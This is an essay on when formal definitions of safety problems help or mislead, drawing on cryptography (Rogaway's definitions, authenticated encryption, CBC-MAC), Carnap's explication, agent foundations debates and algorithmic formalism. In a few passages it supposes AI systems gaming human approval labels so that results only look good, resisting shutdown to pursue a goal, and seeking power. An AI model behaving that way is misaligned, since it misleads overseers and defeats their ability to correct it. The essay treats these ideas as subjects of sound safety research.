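# When formalizing a safety problem helps and when it misleads

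## What it means to formalize a safety problem

Formalizing a safety problem means replacing an informal goal or worry with a mathematical statement that people can prove, refute or optimize. Most people know roughly what informal goals like "keep this message secret", "treat these people fairly" and "let yourself be switched off" mean, but nobody can prove a theorem about them without first defining them precisely. Researchers in cryptography, machine learning and AI safety have spent decades turning such goals into definitions, with mixed results. Formalizing can help with the original problem, but it can also lead people to solve a different one.

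Formalization succeeded in 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined exactly what it means for encryption to keep a message private (now called semantic security). Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits this step with turning cryptography from an art into a science. An example of failure is the definition of robustness in image classifiers as resistance to tiny changes in the pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though a full solution would meet only a necessary condition for real robustness.

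### The parts of a definition

A formal definition precisely specifies what kind of object is being judged, under what conditions, and what counts as success. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer who has written extensively about how definitions work, takes as his first example the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The definition goes back to Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao in the early 1980s.

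Formalizing a problem starts with defining the type of object involved. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is any function $G$ that turns $n$-bit strings into $N$-bit strings, with $N$ larger than $n$. The output doesn't have to look random, so a function that outputs 200 zeros for every 100-bit seed is a pseudorandom generator. The definition is deliberately this broad. Rogaway advises keeping the type of an object separate from the measure of its quality, because we have to say what an object is before we can say what it should achieve.

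Quality comes in through a game. A distinguisher is an algorithm with a button to press. In Game 1, each press draws a fresh random seed $s$ and returns $G(s)$. In Game 0, each press returns $N$ truly random bits. The distinguisher gets no other hint about which game it is in. It presses the button as often as it likes and then outputs a 1 (for Game 1) or a 0. Its advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{outputs 1 in Game 1}] - \Pr[\text{outputs 1 in Game 0}].$$

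A distinguisher that flips a coin has advantage zero. A much better distinguisher against the function that outputs only zeros presses the button once and outputs 1 if the string is all zeros. It is always right in Game 1, and it errs in Game 0 only if 200 random bits are all zero, which has probability $2^{-200}$. Its advantage is therefore $1 - 2^{-200}$, which is almost 1, so the generator is worthless. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) also mentions a slightly less trivial generator, which outputs the seed twice. A distinguisher that checks whether the two halves match has advantage $1 - 2^{-100}$ against it.

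Besides the type, the definition has a threat model, a goal for the adversary, and a measure of success. The threat model fixes what an adversary or environment can do. Here, the adversary can press the button and see outputs, but never seeds. Its goal is to tell the games apart, and the advantage measures its success.

To be useful, the definition must also limit the adversary's effort. Otherwise, a distinguisher could run the generator on all $2^{100}$ possible seeds and output 1 whenever the string it received matches one of the results. At most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings can match, so this attack has an advantage of at least $1 - 2^{-100}$ against every generator of this size, but it takes about $10^{30}$ runs of the generator. Cryptographers limit effort in two ways. Under the asymptotic approach, the seed grows and a generator is secure if every polynomial-time distinguisher's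 advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Under the concrete approach, cryptographers relate advantage to effort, and users decide what counts as secure.

The same parts are easy to find in the image case. The object is a classifier, the adversary may change each pixel by up to, say, 8/255 of its range, the adversary's goal is a wrong label, and the measure is accuracy on a test set. They are much harder to find for a chatbot that should never produce harmful text. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that researchers put almost no limit on what an attacker may type, which leaves the problem without a defined goal or threat model.

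### Faithful and productive definitions

A definition can have every part in place and still be about the wrong thing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought about this in the 1940s, when scholars were arguing over what "probability" means. He used the word explication for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, set out the four criteria he published in 1950:

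- Similarity: the new concept can do duty in most cases where people used the old one.
- Exactness: its rules of use are explicit enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three require.

All four are matters of degree, and Carnap did not think any concept had a single correct replacement.

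Exactness is easy to achieve. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this definition, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. The tension between similarity and fruitfulness matters more for safety. A definition is faithful if it agrees with the informal notion in the cases people care about, and productive if it leads to new constructions, attacks or distinctions that bear on the original problem. It can be either without being the other. Carnap's own example was "fish", which in everyday speech once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them, and accepted the mismatch because the narrower concept supported far more general laws.

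Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that this tension never goes away, because a formal concept that matched the informal one perfectly would reveal nothing new. They also distinguish two kinds of mismatch. The formal concept can include things the informal one excluded, or exclude things the informal one included. The difference hardly matters in zoology, but it matters a great deal in a safety definition, where the first kind of error means approving an unsafe system and the second means rejecting a safe one.

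Cryptography's standard definition of a secure blockcipher errs on the side of caution. A blockcipher uses a key to scramble fixed-size blocks of data, and most encryption relies on one. Under the definition, an adversary who can obtain the scrambled version of any blocks it chooses must still be unable to tell the cipher from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. Few real attackers have that much access. Rogaway concedes that the definition was never meant as a faithful picture of an attacker, but calls it "enormously productive". Ciphers such as AES appear to meet it, and designers can build on it with short proofs. Its lack of realism does little harm, because a cipher that withstands the stronger adversary also withstands weaker ones.

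Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept with a more exact one is "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap answered that many philosophical problems are products of loose language, so nothing of value is lost when the exact version makes the old problem disappear. That answer may work for problems that loose language creates, but it is much weaker for safety, where the original problem, such as a message leaking or a machine hurting someone, remains after the vocabulary changes.

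As a precaution, Carnap recommended clarifying a vague concept with examples before trying to replace it. When he did this for "probability", he found that people used the word for both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. "Fairness" also turned out to have more than one meaning.

### Three ways to fail

Some definitions are wrong because they misclassify a case that matters. In 1995 Rogaway and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a temporary key for a single conversation. In their game, the adversary receives either the real key or a random one and has to tell which, and this test must be its last move. Charles Rackoff soon found an example showing that the definition was too weak for some applications that use the key. Allowing the adversary to make further moves after the test fixed the problem. Rogaway thinks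 first attempts at complex definitions usually contain mistakes like this, but that the mistakes do little damage if the central idea is good.

Other definitions may capture a notion perfectly well, but the notion is of little use. Rogaway's example comes from his own work with Bellare on entity authentication, in which Alice and Bob each end up knowing that they have just spoken to the other. Bob may have left a moment later, and Alice has gained nothing that would help her continue the conversation. Rogaway came to see the goal as "nearly pointless", though he allows that it may be exactly what is needed for smartcards.

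A definition is premature when researchers adopt it as their target before anyone has checked that it fits the informal problem. The fault is in the timing, so rereading the definition will not reveal it. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), the researchers who proposed small pixel changes as a test wanted a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would generalize. Much of the later work on defences presented the toy problem as a serious security concern. The paper recommends that researchers tie such work to a realistic threat model or give another reason for doing it. Lock-in occurs when a field keeps working to a definition after it is widely known not to fit the original problem.

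One warning sign of a flawed definition is a trivial satisfier, an object that meets the definition but plainly fails its purpose. An agent that does nothing satisfies "cause no damage". Rando and colleagues note that a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless. The generator of 200 zeros fits the type but fails badly on the measure, so it is not a trivial satisfier. A trivial satisfier also passes the measure, which means that the definition has left out something people wanted, often usefulness. Looking for one takes an afternoon and is worth doing before proving any theorems.

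### Agents, rewards and policies

Many definitions in AI safety concern agents that act over time, and their usual setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects numerical rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return, $G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, is the total reward with later rewards counting for less, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) writes an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return, as $\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

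*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The only two states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, recharge. It gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

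Suppose a search finds two cans on average, a wait brings in one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose also that searching takes a high battery to low half the time and runs a low battery flat half the time. When the battery runs flat, the robot collects no cans on that step and returns to high after the rescue. With a low battery, the expected return is about 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching, assuming the best choices afterwards. The optimal policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

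If the designer forgets the penalty for being rescued, searching on a low battery is worth 14.5, compared with about 14 for either alternative. The optimal policy is then to search all the time, even though the robot repeatedly runs out of power and the office staff have to fetch it. Sutton and Barto describe the same problem in chess, where an agent rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game.

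### Where people part

Four disagreements separate those who would define a safety problem early from those who would wait.

Researchers disagree about whether safety notions can be defined exactly. Rogaway defends what he calls the definitional viewpoint, which holds that technical goals can be defined formally and that studying the definitions helps with the goals themselves. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers use "safety" in many conflicting senses, and that a system can be unsafe even if it meets a well-intentioned specification, the formal statement its builders check it against. Nguyen expects less of definitions in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that work on concepts clarifies what someone is asserting and how far the assertion extends, but doesn't settle what the word finally means.

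People also disagree about whether proofs carry over to real systems. Every definition contains a model, and the models in cryptography ignore, among other things, the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they leak. In Rogaway's experience, such models often work anyway. There is a similar gap in AI safety. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, but their theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained system's policy may not be optimal.

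Rogaway's evidence on whether definitions trap a field is mixed. He argues that the early choice of asymptotic definitions hid questions of efficiency, and that theorists and practitioners drifted apart, hardly noticing that there was an alternative. But the concrete approach did later emerge and changed the work people do, and he also believes that definitions change and are abandoned more often than people think.

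It is unclear whether anyone can tell a productive definition from a premature one in advance. Rogaway judges definitions by what people later do with them. Chen likewise holds that only the future can show whether a definition was fruitful, though some kinds tend to do better than others. If hindsight is the only test, nobody can follow the advice to choose the productive definition at the time. Rogaway does suggest looking at practice that theory has not yet reached, reasoning that practitioners are unlikely to spend their days on a pointless problem.

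## The case for defining the problem early

Those who want to define a safety problem early argue that, without a definition, people cannot tell exactly what they are aiming for or whether they have achieved it. Rogaway makes this case from his experience in cryptography. He says that definitions "aren't about formalism; they're about ideas", and complains that many people see them as a tedious formality. If someone asks what a digital signature accomplishes, he thinks the right answer is a definition, not an algorithm or an example. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a loosely stated goal becomes dangerous once a powerful system optimizes for it.

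### Authenticated encryption

Rogaway's best evidence is authenticated encryption, which lets two people who share a secret key send each other messages that outsiders can neither read nor forge. People pursued this goal for decades, but nobody defined it until about 2000, mainly, he thinks, because "nobody noticed there was anything that needed to be defined". Cryptographers already had a definition of privacy, and another for authentication tags, the short codes that a sender attaches to a message to prove where it came from. People who wanted both just encrypted the message and attached a tag.

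Encrypting a message and attaching an authentication tag doesn't always keep the message secret. A good tag only has to be impossible to forge, and it remains so if we add a plain copy of the message to it. Anyone who sees the tag can then read the message, even though the message was also encrypted. Nobody would build this tag, but it shows that secure encryption and a secure tag can be insecure when combined. Until there was a definition of security for the combination, people couldn't say what it would mean for one to work.

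Rogaway's definition has two contests. In both, the adversary chooses messages to encrypt, each with a nonce, a number that should never repeat. In the privacy contest, the adversary receives either the real ciphertexts or random strings of the same length, and has to tell which. In the authenticity contest, the ciphertexts are always real, and the adversary wins by producing a new one that the receiver accepts. Some ciphers combine the message with a random-looking string, so that flipping any bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. Such a cipher can protect privacy very well, but an adversary can win the authenticity contest every time by asking for one ciphertext and flipping a bit.

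Shortly after the definition appeared, a cryptographer named Jutla proposed a scheme that achieved both goals with little more computation than privacy alone usually takes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then released its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway read the description and broke the scheme in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway's later account, in *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019), gives the time as minutes and adds that the NSA had described the scheme as the product of a year and a half of work. He says he is not a skilled cryptanalyst, and that his advantage over the NSA's designers was understanding a definition of authenticated encryption.

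He explains that a definition sets the rules and the goal of a game, so an attacker can search for moves that obey the rules and defeat the goal. He even says that whoever first defines a complicated goal will normally break all the existing protocols for it without much effort.

It is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to the definition, because Rogaway had helped write one of the first definitions of authenticated encryption and so had also spent a long time thinking about how such schemes go wrong. The definition also came after decades of practice and built on a line of earlier definitions going back to Goldwasser and Micali. The episode is therefore good evidence that leaving a mature problem undefined is harmful, but weaker evidence that people should define a problem they have only just begun to understand.

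Garbled circuits went undefined for even longer. Andrew Yao described them in talks in the 1980s as a way for two people to compute something from their combined data without showing it to each other. One person scrambles the circuit that does the computation, replacing the zeros and ones on its wires with random-looking tokens, and the other runs the scrambled circuit without knowing what the tokens mean. More than a thousand papers used the idea, but for about 25 years nobody defined what a garbled circuit was supposed to achieve. Rogaway thinks this was because people saw garbled circuits as a technique for solving other problems.

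When he and his colleagues did write a definition, the obvious first attempt was wrong because it required a scrambled circuit to reveal nothing except the final output. Real ones always reveal something more, such as their size, so the definition also had to specify what may leak. They also found errors in published papers that had assumed ordinary garbling was safe against an adversary who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol runs. Their work made garbling faster too, at about 7.5 nanoseconds per gate, though Rogaway credits much of the speed to a cleaner way of describing circuits.

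Definitions can also spread mistakes quickly. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks defined a kind of authenticated encryption for devices that must encrypt a message as it arrives. They meant the encryption to stay secure even if a nonce repeated. Two years later, a dozen entries in an international competition claimed to meet the definition. Rogaway and his colleagues then showed that the definition didn't guarantee the privacy people expected when nonces repeat. The exact definition made the fault easier to find, but by then a lot of people had designed ciphers around it.

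### True Names

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022), who works on the mathematical theory of agents, gives a different reason to want exact definitions. He starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes it hard. He illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory, which made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, then made nails like lumps of steel when they switched to rewarding total weight.

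He expects the same problem with an AI that people train by labelling its plans as good or bad. The labels seem like a reasonable proxy because, in everyday life, things that look good to us usually are good. But a powerful optimizer would look for whatever earns a good label most reliably, and might arrange a world that looks wonderful to the labellers but contains nothing of value. The results would look fine at first glance, so nobody could count on noticing the problem in time.

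Wentworth thinks some concepts have what he calls a True Name, a mathematical formulation that keeps working however hard someone optimizes against it. He therefore disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law is unavoidable. His example is an electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. Its designers make sure that the signal has zero correlation with the secret data inside, but an adversary recovers some of the data by using more complicated statistics. Zero mutual information would have prevented this, however clever the adversary was.

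A small example shows the difference. Suppose the secret $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks $Y = X^2$. The average of $X$ is 0, and so is the average of $XY = X^3$, so the covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = 0 - 0 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.$$

The correlation is therefore also zero. But an adversary who sees $Y = 0$ knows that the secret is 0, and one who sees $Y = 1$ knows that it is either −1 or 1. The leak raises the adversary's chance of guessing correctly from one third to two thirds.

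Mutual information measures how much the leak reduces uncertainty about the secret. Before the leak, the uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Afterwards, it is zero a third of the time and one bit the rest of the time, or about 0.67 bits on average. So

$$I(X;Y) \approx 1.58 - 0.67 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, and this one is a parabola. Mutual information still works under optimization because it is zero only when the two signals are statistically independent, and then anything the adversary computes from the leak is also independent of the secret.

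The guarantee covers only the variables the designers thought to include, as a reader of Wentworth's post pointed out. Suppose the secret is a single random bit, the device's power use is another, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the two differ. The radio signal alone has zero mutual information with the secret, and so does the power use, but an adversary who sees both can work out the secret with certainty. Designers could avoid this by measuring the mutual information between the secret and all the signals combined, but they would first have to think of every channel the adversary might observe, including the electricity meter and the machine's vibration.

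Another objection was that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two independent coins might both land heads, heads, tails, and the mutual information in that sample would be about 0.92 bits even though the coins have nothing to do with each other. Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless as long as they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy $\hat{u}$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $u$. If $\hat{x}$ is the best option according to the proxy and $x^*$ is the option that is really best, then

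$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Optimizing the proxy therefore gives a result at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true optimum. In the nail factory, counting nails was a good proxy while the factory made ordinary nails and a terrible one once it started making tiny nails. In Wentworth's view, Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail in new situations, not approximation as such. This seems right, but the difficulty is then to show that a proxy is close everywhere, including in situations nobody has seen.

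Readers also argued about what makes a True Name work. Wentworth originally called it a sufficiently precise formulation. One reader objected that precision can be the opposite of generality, and that True Names seem to be general. Wentworth agreed and changed "precise" to "robust". The reader thought this was closer but still described only a consequence of being a True Name, much as "hard to push" describes a consequence of inertia. Wentworth more or less accepted that too, so the concept of a True Name still has no True Name of its own. Precision alone isn't enough, since the stopwatch definition of intelligence is perfectly precise and still isn't a True Name.

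Wentworth's test for a formulation is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He also suggests looking for a formulation that turns up in many different instances.

People wouldn't need to define the problem early if they could stumble on a solution first, and Wentworth admits that they sometimes do. Markets and reputation produced decent nails long before economists had a theory of either, and people could see that the one-time pad, which hides a message with a random key of the same length, was secure before anyone proved it. But people have also accidentally got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and could usually try again. Wentworth doubts they will be able to try again with a powerful AI whose failures look like successes. The strength of his case for urgency depends largely on whether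 he is right about that.

### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, Wentworth's field, look for mathematical accounts of concepts such as goals, optimization and world models, which they hope to use to make AI safe. They mostly prove theorems and do few experiments, and others have asked how these researchers would find out if their definitions were wrong.

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends the approach by comparing it to the theory of computation. What a computer can compute doesn't depend on whether it is made of transistors or gears, so once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without further experiments. They worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair thinks a theory of agents could develop in the same way. He works by reading mathematics books and trying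 to prove theorems, and says he has never felt the need for an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and he thinks existing AI models don't display what he is trying to explain.

Altair doesn't claim that pure thought is enough. He says Archimedes could not have come up with the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. But Altair believes that researchers today have seen enough agents to get started.

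He describes Alan Turing as working out the theory in order to build better computers, but a commenter pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics. The definition still came before the machines, which matters most for the comparison. However, Turing had a precisely stated question to answer, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for one.

An anonymous critic replied to Altair's post that for every simplified mathematical model that predicts the world well, there are "a million times more similar-looking mathematical models" that don't, and we can only tell them apart by testing them against evidence. We remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and computation may be an unusually easy concept to formalize. The critic also thought it odd to say that there is nothing to experiment on, since humans and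 current AI models are both at least somewhat like agents, and asked why we should trust a theory that doesn't apply to either of them when it comes to the first really powerful AI.

Another commenter, aysja, answered that many of science's most important ideas, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory, came from thinking hard. aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes could justify a lot of failed theorizing. The critic replied that the successful theories in physics survived because people later tested them.

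Altair said he does intend to apply his theory and worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. But after more than three years he doesn't have a theory to test yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. A third commenter, Cole Wyeth, gave a modest example of a prediction that seems to have worked. He had expected language models to approximate an idealized method of prediction from the theory of computation reasonably well without special training, and they apparently do, though he called the evidence very loose.

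In June 2026 the dispute turned to whether "agent foundations needs more empirical grounding" is a coherent demand. One argument was that it isn't. On this view, if there is a self-contained theory of agency, it needs no experiments, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of what is computable. If there is no such theory, researchers should drop the idea and experiment on whatever real problems are left.

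This may be true of a finished theory, but nobody has one. People choosing between half-formed definitions don't know which will end up in the textbooks, and evidence could help them choose. Gathering that evidence is compatible with the argument, but only as work outside agent foundations proper. Someone still has to do that work, so the classification leaves the practical question largely unresolved.

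*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, also from June 2026, is gloomier about the field and says its progress has not brought the goal noticeably closer. Nobody has shown that the goal is impossible, though. The post, which was still under revision, suggests asking how much a theory of agency would have to assume about our universe, and compares several levels at which people study computation. What a Turing machine can compute is pure mathematics, but the claim that only polynomial-time algorithms are practical is about our world, and what a chip does depends on physics. A definition of agency could therefore be good at the most abstract level and still too general to help anyone build a safe system.

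A wrong definition can also go unnoticed for much longer in agent foundations than in Rogaway's cases. Soon after authenticated encryption was defined, cryptographers had real schemes to check against the definition, and the NSA's scheme failed within a day. Agent foundations has no comparable set of designs for safe, powerful agents.

AI that can prove theorems has made early definitions more urgent. In late 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicted that proofs would soon be easy to produce and that the hard part would be knowing what to ask. It urged safety researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare lists of questions in advance. Its author, an undergraduate, then spent a few weeks learning Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and found that most of the objects needed, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity, had not been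 defined in it. The project to define them quickly grew too big for the author to do alone.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, from 2026, describes amateurs getting working proofs of career-making theorems from a chatbot. But when people in the discussion asked which safety problems mathematicians could take on, one commenter answered that many in agent foundations are either too hard or too poorly defined. For example, some theories of decision-making need an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists to examine, so someone has to decide what properties a sensible answer should have before there is anything to prove. The commenter thought progress was possible if people could make the problems tractable while keeping them relevant to AI.

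## The case for waiting before defining it

People who would rather wait to define a safety problem worry that researchers will choose what to work on based on a definition written before anyone understood the problem. If the definition is wrong, researchers may not notice, because proving theorems about it feels like progress. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Rogaway, who usually favors defining problems early.

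### Two traps

In 2021, Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher with a PhD in theoretical computer science, described two traps in deconfusion, which means getting clear enough about a vague concept to reason with it. When his informal arguments fell apart under questioning, as they often did, he was tempted to go back to equations, which felt more like real work.

In the first trap, a researcher quickly writes down an ad hoc formula and then studies it. The researcher is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they don't check whether the formula fits the concept.

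Shimi had done this himself with goal-directedness, the degree to which a system behaves as though it is pursuing a goal. The concept matters because many arguments about dangerous AI assume a system with a goal, which might resist shutdown to achieve it. Shimi proposed measuring goal-directedness from behaviour alone. For each possible goal, he used four numbers: how complicated the goal is, how often the system reaches it in different environments, how quickly it does so compared with an optimal policy, and how well the goal explains the system's actions. He first called this a definition, then called the numbers "sufficient statistics", which implies that nothing else about the system's behaviour is relevant.

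Wentworth objected that Shimi had made the numbers seem relevant but hadn't shown that nothing else was. The formulas also contained arbitrary choices. To calculate how well a goal explained an action, Shimi compared the action's value with that of the best one available. Adding the same constant to every value changed the score, even though it leaves the system's preferences unchanged. For example, if we measure the shortfall as a fraction of the best action's value, a system that chooses an action worth 8 when the best is worth 10 has a shortfall of 20%. Adding 90 to both values reduces the shortfall to 2%, so the same goal seems to explain the same behaviour much better. Anyone optimizing for a good score could add an enormous constant.

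Shimi came to agree. He compared his informal requirements to a set of equations with many solutions, and said it was misleading to present one of them as the answer. Another reader had asked whether a low score was supposed to mean a safer system, and Shimi had replied that he was still working on the connection. He had even argued that he didn't need to look at applications, but later decided this was wrong. He now suggests imagining that a new formula has failed and looking for the reason. Wentworth recommends defining a concept for one application at a time, and trying at least three before looking for a general definition.

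The other trap is judging a definition by the standards of mathematicians, who admire elegance, generality and advanced techniques. Shimi thinks most useful definitions in alignment need only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. A more elegant definition is worse if it leaves out an important detail. Richard Ngo has criticized models of ideal agents on similar grounds.

Mutual information, Wentworth's example of a True Name, has a problem of this kind. A cryptographic hash function turns a number into a string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the number. Suppose someone hashes a long random number, hashes the next number, and deletes both numbers. The first string almost certainly determines the second, so their mutual information is about as high as it can be, but nobody with a real computer could find the connection. Designers who insisted on zero mutual information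 would have to reject most of the encryption people use today. A messier definition that limits the adversary's computing power is much more useful.

### Changing the subject

Strawson's objection that an exact substitute changes the subject would apply even if researchers chose their definitions carefully. He compared Carnap's method to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) argues that the objection goes beyond this joke. For Strawson, solving a philosophical problem means finding where our reasoning went wrong and explaining why it seemed right. For example, the same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and we may wonder whether it is really either. Measuring its exact temperature with a thermometer doesn't answer that question or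 explain why it puzzled us.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, and that nobody would criticize a bacteriologist for using a more specialized tool to cut thin slices. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist's problem isn't about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the ordinary concept. Many people with safety concerns are in the philosopher's position. A defendant who asks whether a court's risk score is fair wants to know whether it is fair in the ordinary sense, not whether it meets a formal definition with the same name.

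Maher thinks exact concepts can still help with the original question, and gives an example from the theory of evidence. The philosopher Jean Nicod claimed that seeing something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all Fs are G. Maher tried to state this exactly and found that Nicod hadn't specified what else the observer already knows. He assumed the observer had no other evidence, and proved that the exact version was false. This alone didn't refute Nicod, but Maher's exact concept had matched the ordinary one in other cases, and the proof still made sense when he translated it back into ordinary terms. Strawson allowed that formal models could sometimes be "of great help". His objection is therefore strongest against people who prove a theorem and never translate it back into ordinary terms.

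Green and Viljoen (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Realism* that computer scientists often make this mistake when they try to solve social problems. Building partly on work by Selbst and colleagues about the limits of abstraction, they criticize what they call algorithmic formalism, which means treating algorithms as neutral, considering only what mathematics can express, and assuming an algorithm will suit any problem.

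They compare it to legal formalism, which dominated American legal thought from about 1860 to the First World War. Judges tried to deduce their decisions from a few general principles without considering the effects. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court rejected a limit on working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in his dissent that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases". The legal realists later argued that a principle such as liberty could support conflicting decisions, so judges who claimed only to be applying it were making policy.

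Green and Viljoen see the same fault in traffic models that assume more road capacity will reduce congestion, when people actually drive more once the new roads are built. Similarly, researchers who design risk scores for courts often treat the reoffending rate as fixed, although a different policy might lower it. Supporters of risk scores argue that a formula forces society to be explicit about trade-offs, such as that between fairness and low crime. Green and Viljoen answer that this only works for the trade-offs in the formula, which usually leaves out the question of whether to detain people before trial at all.

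Green and Viljoen also doubt that adding the missing considerations to the formula would be enough. When families blocked one algorithm, its designers wrote that the families' concerns "can be modeled as objectives within our general formulation". When researchers found that facial recognition worked worst on dark-skinned women, most people responded by trying to make it more accurate, which did nothing about the harm it can do when it works. If Green and Viljoen are right, waiting for a better formula won't help either, because some of the important questions are about whether to use a formula at all.

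The comparison with law is suggestive, but *Lochner* may have been a bad decision because of the judges' beliefs about contracts rather than their formal reasoning. Green and Viljoen want computer scientists to learn other ways of thinking in addition to formal methods, which they say are necessary for distributing water and predicting the weather.

### How definitions shaped cryptography

Rogaway argues that definitions reflect and reinforce the culture of the people who write them. His main example is the choice between asymptotic security, in which keys or seeds grow without limit, and concrete security, in which they have a fixed size. The founders of modern cryptography came from theoretical computer science, where asymptotic definitions were normal. These definitions were also convenient because they let people simply call a scheme secure.

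Asymptotic definitions didn't suit blockciphers, which have a fixed size. AES, for example, always scrambles blocks of 128 bits. Trying every key would take an impractically long time, but that time is fixed, so by asymptotic standards the attack is efficient and every blockcipher is broken. Theorists therefore had little to say about the ciphers in everyday use. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that they studied how to build a blockcipher from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The designers of UNIX had needed to build a one-way function from a blockcipher. Practitioners disliked the theorists' language and slow constructions, and the two groups went to different conferences. When Rogaway left MIT for IBM, he had never heard of Kerberos, an authentication system developed at MIT.

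At IBM, he and Mihir Bellare wanted to prove the security of CBC-MAC, a standard way of making authentication tags with a blockcipher. They thought at first that this was impossible, but they managed it with Joe Kilian in 1994 by using concrete security. Suppose an adversary sees tags for $q$ messages, each made of $m$ blocks of $n$ bits, and then tries to forge a tag for another message of the same length. They showed that

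$$\text{chance of forgery} \le \text{advantage against the cipher} + \frac{2q^2m^2}{2^n},$$

where the advantage is that of an attack on the cipher that takes about as much effort as the forgery. For a billion one-kilobyte messages and AES, $q$ is about $2^{30}$, $m$ is $2^6$ and $n$ is 128. The last term is then $2^{1+60+12-128} = 2^{-55}$, so using CBC-MAC adds almost nothing to the risk that someone will break AES itself. An engineer can use this number to decide how many messages to send before changing the key.

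Rogaway thinks asymptotic definitions widened the gap between theory and practice, though he doesn't think they created it, since many fields have such a gap. He points out that an experienced reader can usually extract a concrete result from an asymptotic proof. Even so, he believes cryptography might have developed quite differently if concrete security had been prominent from the beginning.

One of his own definitions also failed to meet some of its users' needs. In 1997 he and three colleagues defined encryption for people who share a secret key. They assumed that encryption must use fresh random bits and should protect only privacy. He says they didn't choose these assumptions, because they "didn't see any alternative". But users often assumed that encryption also proved where a message came from, and programmers often failed to supply good random bits. Many users also needed to authenticate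 information that they couldn't encrypt, such as the address on a message. The definitions of authenticated encryption that he and his colleagues developed between 2000 and 2006 dealt with all three problems.

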